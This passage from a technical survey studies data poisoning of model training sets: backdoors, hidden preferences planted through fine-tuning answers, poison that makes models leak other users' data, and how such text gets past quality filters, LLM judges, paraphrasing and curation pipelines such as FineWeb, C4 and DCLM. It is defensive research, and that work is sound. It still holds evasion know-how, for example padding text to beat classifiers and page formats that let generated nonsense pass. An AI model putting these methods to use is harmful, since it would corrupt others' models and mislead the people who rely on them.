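The argument is weaker against poison. Glaze has to protect a style against every future method for as long as anyone might want to copy it, whereas Nightshade only has to get past the filters in use when a developer next trains a model. A detector that appears a year later will clean the next dataset but won't repair a model already trained on the last one, and the developer may have to go back to an older version. The attacker can also study the new detector and publish new pictures made to evade it. Before each training run, the developer can filter out poison that has already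 been published, but only if a detector for that kind of poison exists and the developer uses it.

In some datasets, an attacker can replace pictures after the dataset's creators have filtered them. LAION and many others are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls an address, perhaps after buying an expired domain, can change the picture found there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture so that developers can reject any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets they examined now do this. Developers who check the hashes lose some harmless data, because they also reject pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed. Developers who don't check them have to run the CLIP filter again on the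 downloaded files, since the original scores may belong to different pictures.

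## Experiments on poisoned text

An attacker can change every pixel in an image imperceptibly, but the smallest possible change to text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. The visibility of poisoned text therefore depends on where the attacker puts the harmful signal. Filters find jumbled passages and odd trigger words quite easily. They have done much worse when the signal is spread over thousands of ordinary answers, or when the text is harmless and only its effect on the model is harmful.

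### Adding good words to a bad text

Spammers met this problem long before anyone trained large language models. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied one of their solutions in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). A simple spam filter of that period gave each word a weight and added the weights up:

$$S=b+\sum_{i} w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid\text{spam})}{P(x\mid\text{genuine})}$$

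The constant *b* reflects how common spam is, and the filter blocks a message when *S* is above zero. A spammer can leave the advertisement unchanged and append words that are common in genuine email. Suppose a message scores 12. A word that is ten times as common in genuine email as in spam has a weight of −2.3, so adding six such words lowers the score to about −1.8 and the message passes. Lowd and Meek compared spammers who had to guess which words would help with spammers who could send test messages through the filter. Those who could test needed far fewer words.

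The argument carries over to fastText classifiers, because they also score words separately. Every word and word pair has a fixed score, and the average of these scores gives the log-odds that a document belongs with the good examples. If a passage has *m* features with an average score of *a*, and the attacker surrounds it with *n* features that average *g*, the document reaches a cutoff *c* when

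$$\frac{ma+ng}{m+n}\ge c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ge m\,\frac{c-a}{g-c}$$

provided that *g* is above *c*. The threshold of 0.033 in the OLMo 2 report corresponds to log-odds of about −3.4. A 200-word passage that averages −6 would then need about 220 words of padding that averages −1 (ignoring word pairs, to keep the sum simple).

Averaging limits the attack in one way. Padding a text with good words can keep raising its total score, but can't raise its average above that of the padding. To reach a pipeline's top quality tier, the padding itself must therefore be top-quality text. On the web it must also be real prose, because a bare list of good words would fail the rules on repetition and sentence form. An attacker who posts a comment under a good article doesn't have to write that prose, because the article serves as the padding.

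Padding matters mostly for text whose wording gives it away, such as advertising or abuse. The false article about the Danube needs none.

### Poison optimised for effect alone

An attacker who cares only about the effect on the model can let an algorithm write the text. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) did this for a harmless purpose, to let the owner of a dataset prove that a company had trained on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and adds poison that teaches the model to connect the two. Neither sequence appears in the training data, so the company can't find the secret by searching for repeated strings.

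The poison works by imitating the training effect of the secret. Let *g*<sub>s</sub> be the gradient that a model would receive from learning the secret response after the secret prompt, and *g*(*x*) the gradient from an ordinary training passage *x*. The search looks for

$$\max_{x}\ \cos\big(g_s,\,g(x)\big)$$

that is, a passage that pushes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the secret would. Tokens can't change gradually, so the algorithm first treats each position as a weighted mixture of all possible tokens, improves the weights step by step, and then draws actual tokens from the result.

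Bouaziz and colleagues trained new models from scratch on data containing this poison. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the poison made up less than 0.005% of the 10 billion training tokens. They checked how often the tokens of the secret responses appeared among the model's most likely predictions. A model not trained on the poison would have a given token among its top 20 about once in 2,500 tries. The probability of matching the poisoned model's result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poison had no clear effect on ordinary benchmarks, and poison made with one size of model also worked on other sizes.

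The poisoned text is a run of names, word fragments and stray punctuation with no grammar. A quality classifier from NVIDIA labelled every poisoned passage as low quality. This is unsurprising, because the search scored passages only on their gradients, and only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences are readable. Bouaziz and colleagues note that they did not try to make the text stealthy and that later work could make it stealthier.

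They also report that a perplexity filter would catch the poison, but their figures are hard to interpret. Under a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the poison had an average perplexity of 8.6 and a minimum of 6.2. If 8.6 is an ordinary perplexity, the model found the jumbled text easier to predict than most web articles. The figures may instead be natural logarithms, which would make the average about 5,400 and the minimum about 490. They report neither the unit nor a figure for clean text, so the classifier result is better evidence, although they don't report how much clean text the classifier would also have labelled as low quality.

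An ordinary filter would therefore stop the powerful poison in *Winter Soldier*, because nobody designed it to pass. An attacker could add a limit on perplexity or a minimum quality score to the search. Qi and colleagues' experiments with images suggest that such limits would weaken the poison, but how much is unknown for text. The poison also had to be repeated several times to reach the intended share of the data, and a web pipeline would remove exact copies.

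### Odd triggers and fluent ones

Many early backdoors in text used a rare word or a meaningless string as the trigger. ONION, a defence that researchers at Tsinghua University proposed in 2020, looks for such words by deleting them one at a time. For each word *x*<sub>i</sub> in a text *d*, it computes

$$f_i=\mathrm{PPL}(d)-\mathrm{PPL}(d\text{ without }x_i)$$

and removes the word if *f*<sub>i</sub> is above a threshold. Take a sentence of 12 tokens with a perplexity of 40, and insert a string to which the language model gives a probability of one in a million. If the string doesn't affect the other predictions, the perplexity rises to 87. Deleting it brings the figure back down to 40, while deleting any ordinary word changes much less.

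ONION suits short texts. In a long document, one odd string barely changes the overall perplexity, so a developer would have to apply the test to short windows. The method also runs the language model separately for every word. For thousand-word documents, that would multiply the already heavy computation of perplexity filtering by roughly a thousand. ONION is meant mainly for checking the inputs to a finished classifier, where there is little text.

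Attackers responded with fluent triggers, such as an ordinary sentence, a particular grammatical construction or a style of writing like the language of the Bible. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence doesn't make the rest much easier to predict, so the test misses the trigger. The trigger still has to occur with the unwanted response across the poisoned examples, and a developer could look for that pairing. But many constructions and styles in ordinary text also go with particular content, a difficulty Khaddaj and colleagues raised about strong features in general.

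### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a language model on thousands of example prompts with good answers. Another model often writes these answers, so whoever runs that model controls the entire dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested what someone with that control could do.

Draganov and colleagues built on *subliminal learning*, a 2025 result in which a model with a preference for owls generates strings of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference. The effect nearly disappeared when the two models came from different families. Draganov and colleagues replaced the numbers with answers to the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset. They instructed a "teacher" model to give very short answers and to favour a chosen target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph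 Stalin or the United Kingdom). They then used about a hundred search patterns to delete every answer that mentioned the target or anything closely connected to it. They also had the language model GPT-5.1-mini check each answer three times, and discarded the answer if any check found a trace of favour.

The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. A typical answer in the pro-UK set defines an API as "A software intermediary." For a clean counterpart to this data, the teacher answered the same prompts briefly without the instruction to favour anything.

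The researchers asked each newly trained "student" model 50 questions such as "Name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. With Google's Gemma 3 as the teacher, four student models named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on the clean counterpart. The students included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, so the preference passed between unrelated models.

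Draganov and colleagues then tried eleven defences on the data, including a control that removed a random tenth of the examples. The table shows how often the student named the target after each. The target columns are for GPT-4.1 mini, the only student tested with all eleven, and the last column averages over four students and four targets. "Informed" versions of a defence used either a full description of the attack or a clean copy of the dataset for comparison.

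| Data after | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Average, four students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 56% |
| Word-frequency filter | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 52% |
| Word-frequency filter, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 53% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 48% |
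| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | – |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | – |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | – |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | – |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | – |
| *Clean counterpart, no poison* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.25% |

Each entry for GPT-4.1 mini comes from one training run and 50 questions, so chance could easily move it by 10 points, as the random removal did for the UK. Most of the differences in the table are therefore too small to interpret. Paraphrasing clearly weakened three of the attacks, and the trained classifier stopped the Stalin attack and weakened the Catholicism attack.

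### Why the outlier filters had little to find

The results for activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest are weaker evidence than they seem. These detectors look for a minority of examples that differ from a clean majority, but every example in these experiments was poisoned, so removing the most unusual ones still leaves only poison. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for spectral signatures also assumes that the network's own representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones, whereas Draganov and colleagues used a general-purpose encoder that had never trained on the poison.

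The detectors' failure matters when a supplier controls a whole dataset, because that supplier could poison all of it. It is weak evidence about whether the same detectors would find a few poisoned examples in a mostly clean corpus.

The trained classifier learned from labelled examples of all four poisons, which no real defender would have. It sorted examples it hadn't seen into five classes (clean data and the four targets) and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the poison does leave a faint trace in single answers. The classifier was best at recognising the Stalin examples, which fits with its success against that attack. The smaller size of the filtered dataset doesn't explain this success, because filtering left 9,346 examples for Stalin and only 4,266 for the UK, where the attack still worked.

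A faint trace in each answer can add up to a strong one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each answer makes it 1% more likely that the writer favours the UK. No single answer would justify removal. Over 10,000 independent answers, the odds grow by a factor of

$$1.01^{10{,}000}\approx 10^{43}$$

A developer who knew what to look for could thus be confident that a dataset was poisoned but unable to tell which examples to remove. This is one reason to judge a dataset from a single supplier as a whole. Draganov and colleagues recommend such dataset-level checks, along with records of where the data came from.

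### Language-model judges

A language-model judge can assess what a text means, which none of the filters in the public web pipelines described earlier do. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that their judges worked on older attacks. A judge with no advance knowledge flagged suspicious-looking themes in a thousand examples, then removed every example that contained a strange trigger word. A judge with advance knowledge removed all of the poison from two datasets that plant an unwanted trait through innocent-looking facts, one of them about Israeli dishes. A word-frequency filter caught none of the poison in the dishes dataset. In another test, 1,035 answers to harmless quiz questions secretly encoded information. A judge with the codebook found all of them and flagged none of 1,035 ordinary answers.

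The informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned answers from the four main attacks. From the pro-UK set, it removed an answer that named tea as a liquid and one that wrote the equation of a line as *y* = *mx* + *c*, the usual form in British schools. From the pro-Stalin set, it removed the password "Vostok77". These are good answers, and a judge strict enough to reject every one like them would also reject a lot of honest data. When the judge had no description of the attack, it flagged about 1% or less of the poisoned answers, compared with 7.8% of the clean counterpart.

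The low rates are partly a result of how Draganov and colleagues made the data. GPT-5.1-mini had read each answer three times and rejected the suspicious ones, and the same model then served as the judge in the defence. The attacker had in effect run the defender's filter in advance, so for the judge this was an adaptive attack. A different or stronger model might have found more. The researchers had not fitted the data to the word-frequency filter or the outlier detectors, and it passed those because they measure something else.

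It's also unclear whether people would notice anything. The answers looked harmless to the researchers, but they ran no formal test with human readers.

### Rewriting the answers

In paraphrasing, a trusted model rewrites every answer, so the developer doesn't need to identify the poison. Rewriting should destroy any signal that depends on exact wording. When GPT-5.1-mini rewrote the answers, the average rate at which students named the target fell from 51% to 36%. This was the largest drop among the defences tested on all four students, but the rate was still far above the clean level.

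A paraphrase has to keep an answer's content, which can carry a preference just as wording can. In one pro-UK example, the answer lists "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." as things people forget when planning a party. The paraphrase replaces the British "Bin liners" with "Trash bags" but keeps the same three items. Most of these answers were also only a few words long. Longer answers would give the paraphraser more to change, but they would also give the teacher more room to express a preference.

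Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between ways of writing and well-known subjects during pretraining, which would let a signal pass from one family of models to another. The signal survives paraphrasing, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. When they pushed a teacher towards the target by altering its internal activations instead of instructing it, its answers praised the target openly, but the students named it at most 26% of the time, which is harder to explain. A filter that removes open praise may therefore leave the more effective poison in place.

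### How much poison the preference needs

The effect depends on the poison's share of the training data. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, a 40% share in both cases. Other researchers have found that some backdoors need a roughly fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the dataset is. A broad preference may behave differently because training on clean examples keeps moving the model back towards its usual answers, whereas examples without the trigger do little to weaken a backdoor.

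The type of prompt mattered too. With 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the student named Catholicism more than half the time. The figure stayed below 20% with the same number of answers to narrower prompts, such as arithmetic questions, where an answer leaves little room for a preference.

The attack worked for four targets, but it also often fails for others. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest student model named the chosen person at least 10 percentage points more often for only 11 of them. For six others, including Pablo Picasso and George Orwell, the rate didn't change. A pro-Stalin dataset that GPT-4.1 wrote had almost no effect on any student, perhaps because GPT-4.1 wouldn't adopt the role.

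The poison also lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The model scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. Even a developer who didn't suspect an attack might notice a drop that large. Asking the finished models about their preferences was also an effective check. A judge thought that "something is off" in every test of the models with a plain preference for Reagan, but also in 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model.

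That check worked much less well on a version with a backdoor. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean. In the other half, a teacher model favouring Reagan reworded the prompts and one favouring Catholicism wrote the answers, and mentions of both were filtered out. The trained models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and the attack survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

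### Contributions that make a model leak

When a company collects fine-tuning data from its users, an attacker controls only a small part of it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies an attacker who wants to learn what other users contributed. The attacker submits ordinary mathematics problems with correct solutions, along with exchanges in which someone asks for a problem on a given topic and is given one of those problems. The model learns to answer such requests with problems from its training data, including those of other users.

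In the main experiments, Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones, so about 2% of the examples were poisoned. They then asked the trained models for problems on several hundred topics. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reproduced 2.4% of the other users' problems almost word for word when trained without poison, and 8.4% when trained with it. The rate rose for all four models on both datasets, though in one case only from 1.19% to 1.28%.

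They tried to find the poison with three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and scores how far each text departs from it. DATE trains a model to detect tokens and sequences that don't belong, and SIK looks for outliers among text embeddings. Each detector flagged the most anomalous 2% of the deduplicated texts. The table gives the share of the poison that each method found, then the share of its flags that were correct.

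| Method | Prompts only | Responses only | Prompts with responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | None found | 38.8% found, 36.9% correct | 14.3% found, 13.6% correct |
| DATE | 40.0% found, 2.0% correct | None found | None found |
| SIK | None found | 2.0% found, 2.0% correct | None found |
| Language-model judge | Not tested | Not tested | 4.1% found, 1.7% correct |

Five of the ten settings found no poison. Flagging examples at random would find about 2% of the poison, and about 2% of the flags would be correct, so SIK's best result is no better than chance. The judge did slightly worse than chance on the share of its flags that were correct. It was told to check whether each example suited the task, answered the request, and was safe and respectful of privacy. A sensible mathematics problem written in reply to a request for one meets all these conditions, because it contains nothing private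 and the harm comes from what the trained model will later reveal.

CVDD did best on responses, probably because the poisoned examples differ from the rest there. Most responses in the dataset are solutions, while the poisoned ones are problems. A developer who knew about the attack could test directly for responses that are problems. The developer could also discard more than 2% of the data, which would do little harm if good examples are plentiful.

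DATE's 40% is less impressive than it looks. The attack used five topics with 20 problems each, so removing duplicates probably reduced the 100 poisoned examples to five different prompts, of which DATE found two. Counting repeated requests would be a simpler defence, since the same request appeared 20 times among 5,140 examples. The detectors couldn't use this repetition because they ran after duplicates were removed. An attacker could evade the count by varying the wording.

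Furukawa and Oprea did not retrain the models after filtering, so the benefit of finding 39% of the poison is uncertain. It might be small, because the Qwen model still reproduced 8.8% of the problems with 50 poisoned examples instead of 100, though using fewer poisoned examples was less effective against some other models. Training the models to predict only responses, not prompts, helped more reliably. They reproduced fewer of the other users' problems in every case, although the poison still had some effect.

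The attack did not need to be tailored to the detectors. Furukawa and Oprea chose the topics that would make the model leak most, and the examples looked normal because they were normal mathematics problems. In this respect, the examples are closer to the false Danube article than to the poisoned Enron emails.

Neither fine-tuning study tested poisoning in a web crawl, where even a 2% share would mean far more pages than most attackers could publish, and the 40% share in *Phantom Transfer*'s mixing experiment would be out of reach. The leak may need a smaller share in a larger dataset, because 100 poisoned examples worked about equally well in datasets of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000. But that fourfold range is too narrow to predict results for a corpus a million times larger, and poisoned web pages would first have to pass a full curation pipeline.

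## Poison run through public curation pipelines

In 2026, two research groups tested how much hostile text gets from a web page into a training corpus. Graf and colleagues followed comments that a stranger might post on other people's pages. Zhang and colleagues followed whole pages and program files from tools that people run to mislead AI crawlers. Both groups used public filters, so they could see which step removed a document and why. The filters usually removed documents because of the page's language or layout, and almost never because of what the text claimed.

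### From comment box to corpus

Graf and colleagues call their method HalfLife. It estimates the chance that an attempt to post on a crawled page puts poison into the finished corpus:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

Each probability applies only to pages that got through the step before. For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they posted nothing on real sites. They took stored copies of pages, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers of their own (37.5 words on average), and ran the altered copies through the Resiliparse extractor and the Dolma 3 filters. For a million crawled pages, their rates multiply out as follows:

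| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Extractor keeps the inserted comment | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Heuristic rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Quality classifier, with a cutoff for each topic | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The last three steps together keep 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain keeps 0.13%. Duplicate removal did not change the result.

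Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, and the finished corpus is much smaller than the crawl, so the surviving comment pages would make up well over 0.13% of the corpus. But an attacker could reach that share only by posting on every page with comments, or about 8.6 billion pages in a crawl the size of Dolma 3's.

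An attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 poisoned documents through, since 1,340 of the 34,000 pages with comments in the table survive, or about one in 25. Posting only on English pages would avoid most of the loss at the language step and might reduce the number to about 2,600. Graf and colleagues estimate that 250 documents would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages, but they count every crawled page, and most have nowhere to post.

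These figures assume that every comment appears on the page. HalfLife counts any page with comments as open to the attacker, but of the 372,883 such pages that the researchers broke down by platform, only 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall rate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would lower it further, but Graf and colleagues did not measure by how much.

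### The page decides

The poison accounts for little of the loss. Only 7.2% of the pages passed the filters with their original comments, compared with 5.5% after the swap. The losses also look normal for this pipeline. The rule and language steps kept about 12% of documents here and about 15% in the real Dolma 3 run.

Graf and colleagues conclude that the poison had no significant effect on filtering, but the 1.7-point difference may be real. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large if both figures come from all of the roughly 4,400 pages that reached the filters. Even if it is real, a poisoned page would pass about three-quarters as often as the same page without poison, which is a minor obstacle for someone who can post thousands of comments.

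This helps explain why GPT-4.1's comments were no more likely to survive after it reworded them. The researchers gave it three kinds of goal: false claims about subjects such as science or medicine, damaging claims about public figures, and statements meant to confuse a future model about who made it.

One comment from this test claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and that this explains the stunts people do there. It passed even though the quality classifier gave the page a score of only 0.003, meaning a 0.3% chance that it belonged with the good examples. The cutoff for its topic, education and jobs, was 0.00001. The pipeline ranks each document against others on the same topic, as *Olmo 3* describes, so a cutoff can be tiny if most pages on that topic score close to zero.

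A fastText classifier averages its word scores on the log-odds scale, where this page is 5.7 units above the cutoff. If the page has 1,000 words besides a comment of average length, the comment supplies 3.6% of the average. To bring the page down to the cutoff, the comment's words would have to score about 158 units lower on average, which no plausible wording would achieve. Nor could a well-written comment raise a page from far below the cutoff to above it. The comment's wording matters only on pages already close to the cutoff, so most of the feedback GPT-4.1 received reflected the rest of the page, which someone else had written.

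An attacker would probably do better by choosing which page to comment on, since anyone can run pages through the public filters first and comment only on those that pass. The main remaining obstacles would be the extractor, which kept 71.9% of the comments, and the chance that the crawler doesn't return or that a moderator deletes the comment first. Graf and colleagues expect attackers to choose sites strategically but don't say how much this would help.

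### When the attacker owns the page

A page's owner can change every word that the classifier averages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* They had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents as Wikipedia-style articles, with instructions to change only the presentation, not the information. Three classifiers then scored both versions from 0 to 5 for educational value.

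| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten documents that rose from 2 or below to the cutoff of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu.) The average score rose in all 26 subject areas that the researchers tried.

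Some of the problem comes from such classifiers' training labels. Developers train a small classifier to imitate the grades that a large language model gives to sample pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to grade 100 pages by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

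Most poor documents stayed below the cutoff after rewriting, so style alone doesn't get an arbitrary page accepted. But the rewriter made only one attempt per page and had no access to the classifiers. An attacker who wrote several versions and kept the best would presumably do better. That rewording failed in HalfLife is therefore weak evidence that quality classifiers resist manipulation, since a commenter controls so little of the text the classifiers score.

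### Advertisements and rewritten text

HalfLife suggests that advertisements hardly work as a way to get text into Common Crawl through other people's pages, though they look like an easier route because anyone can buy them. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. About 93% were empty placeholders for scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run, and none contained a text advertisement.

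They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser and let the scripts run. Most of the ad slots filled, but 76% held a separate document inside a frame, which browsers isolate from the page around it. Another 5.6% put text into the page itself, but this text consisted of Google's own topic suggestions and stray program code, and advertisers had written none of it. The result covers only advertisements that outside networks deliver automatically. A sponsored article that a publisher adds to its own site would reach the filters as ordinary text.

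Poison can also be lost after filtering, because some developers have a language model rephrase web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison from earlier research. They inserted each kind into pages that had already passed every filter, split the text into passages of up to 225 words, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each passage in the style of Wikipedia.

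| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Documents | Share that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters as the answer to a question with a trigger | Trigger and random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Exact repetition of the question after a trigger | The repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Unsafe answers after a trigger | The trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Unsafe answers after a trigger | The unsafe content | 300 | 70.0% |
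| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 300 | 65.3% |

Rewriting is a strong defence against backdoors that depend on a meaningless string, because a careful paraphrase tends to drop the string. In most of the unsafe documents, rewriting removed the trigger but kept the unsafe answer. A model trained on the rewritten documents could still learn something harmful, but the attacker could no longer activate it with a secret word.

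The claims about companies survived because a faithful paraphrase should keep what a text claims. Only 34.3% of the documents also kept the question-and-answer form. Draganov and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they paraphrased fine-tuning data, with a weaker but still substantial effect. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive better than a random string, but Graf and colleagues didn't test this. They used claims about companies in their own training runs because the more artificial poison did so badly here.

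### Auditing fluent errors

A comment is only part of a page, so filters judge the page mostly by its other content. Zhang and colleagues' material provides a cleaner test of whether filters notice bad content, because most of the documents consist entirely of it. Their main source was Poison Fountain, the service behind the faulty text described in the first section. It generates new text or code for each request, and website owners who dislike AI companies can set up their sites to send its output to suspected crawlers.

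The researchers collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, of which 98% were unique, and sorted nearly all of them into 968 texts and 1,003 program files. Three team members then checked a random sample of 322 by hand. They counted a document as defective if it used a programming function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. The three agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.92. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect.)

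| | Program files (164) | Texts (158) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defect | 66.5% | 69.6% |
| Broken logic | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Misuse of a real function | 57.9% | – |
| False fact | – | 41.8% |

One text is a fluent report of a baseball game delayed by bad weather, but one of the teams, the Fort Worth Astros, doesn't exist. One program file contains valid code for saving information about a container image (a program packaged with the files it needs to run), but two branches are swapped, so it saves nothing when there is information to save. Of the 50 texts that the researchers examined for style, 41 resembled technical documentation and 7 read like news.

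The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output. Code and web articles written in good faith also contain errors, and without a matching audit of them it's hard to know how far above normal these error rates are. The rates do show that a large majority of the documents were wrong in some way, which is enough to test whether filtering removes the faulty ones.

### Code passes like real code

For program files, Zhang and colleagues used the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, files with overlong lines or too few letters and digits, and files that are mostly markup. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw files from the code-sharing site GitHub and 95.3% of files from The Stack, a public training set.

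Filtering barely lowered the share of defective files, from 66.5% of the audited files to 65.2% of those that passed. The poisoned code was syntactically valid 99.7% of the time, and only 3.0% of its files tried to import something that the researchers' check couldn't find, compared with 10.0% of files of real code in The Stack. Using that check as a filter would therefore remove real code at more than three times the rate of poisoned code.

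These results concern whether the files would pass if they were in a public repository. StarCoder2's training data comes from repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the files to one. At least one tool already automates the upload.

### Text passes or fails by its form

The results for text varied far more:

| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
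| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Released FineWeb text | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of Poison Fountain than of the raw crawl, mostly because Poison Fountain is in English and only 28% of the crawl is. Of the raw pages that pass the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Most of the poison is written as documentation, so the fairest comparison is with real documentation. C4 kept about half of each, and DCLM kept almost none of either.

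FineWeb's filters removed most of the poison, but 97.2% of the rejected texts fell to a single Gopher rule, which checks whether enough of the words have letters in them. The same rule also removes genuine documentation. FineWeb kept 0.3% of that documentation, compared with 1.6% of the poison written in the same form.

More worryingly, poison that reads like a news report seems to pass FineWeb more easily than the average honest page. If 82% of the poisoned texts are documentation and FineWeb keeps 1.6% of those, they account for only 1.3 points of the 13.0% that survives. The other 11.7 points must come from the remaining 18% of the texts, so about 65% of those passed. The style sample was small, and the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower, but even 50% would be well above the 33.2% for ordinary English pages.

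FineWeb kept 27 of the 158 texts in the audit, and 23 of them (85%) had defects, compared with 69.6% of all the texts. With so few documents, the difference could be chance, but there's no sign that the filter was more likely to keep correct texts.

The last row roughly shows how accurate the rebuilt pipelines are. Text that has already passed the FineWeb pipeline should almost always pass an exact copy of it, but about 15% failed the rebuilt one. Differences of a few points between rows are therefore not very meaningful.

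### A classifier and its pipeline disagree

DCLM is the only pipeline in the table with a learned quality classifier, but the classifier does not explain the 0.1% in the DCLM column. When Zhang and colleagues ran the classifier by itself, it accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, almost four times the rate for real English pages from the raw crawl (11.2%).

DCLM applies heuristic rules first, including the one about letters, and runs its classifier last, so it rejects documents that the classifier would have accepted. A document has to pass every step. Suppose the rules pass 10 documents in 100 and the classifier would accept 43 in 100. If the two results were unrelated, about 4 in 100 would pass both. If the classifier would accept mostly documentation, and the rules have already removed it, the number falls close to zero.

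The classifier's scores probably reflect its training examples. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes positive examples much like Dolma 3's: a mix of synthetic instructions and simple explanations from Reddit. Technical documentation is similar in that it also explains how to do things. *Gaperon* also reports a test that mixed text resembling test questions into a large web corpus to see how several classifiers ranked it. It concludes that DCLM's classifier would be especially likely to increase the share of leaked test questions in training data.

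Iocaine is a *crawler tarpit*, a tool that wastes a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Its pages contain titles, strings of words and links but no article, yet DCLM's classifier accepted 89.7% of them when it scored them directly. In the full pipeline, none reached the classifier, because the language filter removed 94% and the Gopher rules removed the rest. Old rules about form thus keep out some very bad text that the newer classifier would accept.

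### Nonsense with full stops

Another tarpit, Nepenthes, produces text with a *Markov generator*, a program that chooses each word based on which words tend to follow the previous few. The result looks like prose for half a sentence at a time but has no overall meaning. The three text pipelines kept between 2.0% and 6.7% of Nepenthes pages.

Zhang and colleagues found that this low rate had more to do with the pages' layout than with their lack of meaning. They filled a different page design, copied from a tarpit that a blogger had built, with Markov text trained on nineteenth-century scientific prose. They then changed one property of the page at a time:

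| Page format | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the ends of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
| More symbols | 0.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| Common function words removed | 4.2% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| 60 links per page instead of 5 | 91.9% | 28.6% | 0.0% |

Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph raised the survival rate of meaningless generated pages in the FineWeb pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%. Text from FineWeb itself survived at a rate of 84.8%. When the generator used modern web text as its source, the generated pages' rate rose to 96.7%.

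The three pipelines also respond to different properties. FineWeb removes pages with extra symbols, but the symbols make no difference under C4, which doesn't use the Gopher rules. Extra links matter only under C4, because FineWeb's extractor discards a long list of links as navigation before any filter runs. DCLM's classifier rejected every page of this particular nonsense in the basic format, though that result depends on the source text.

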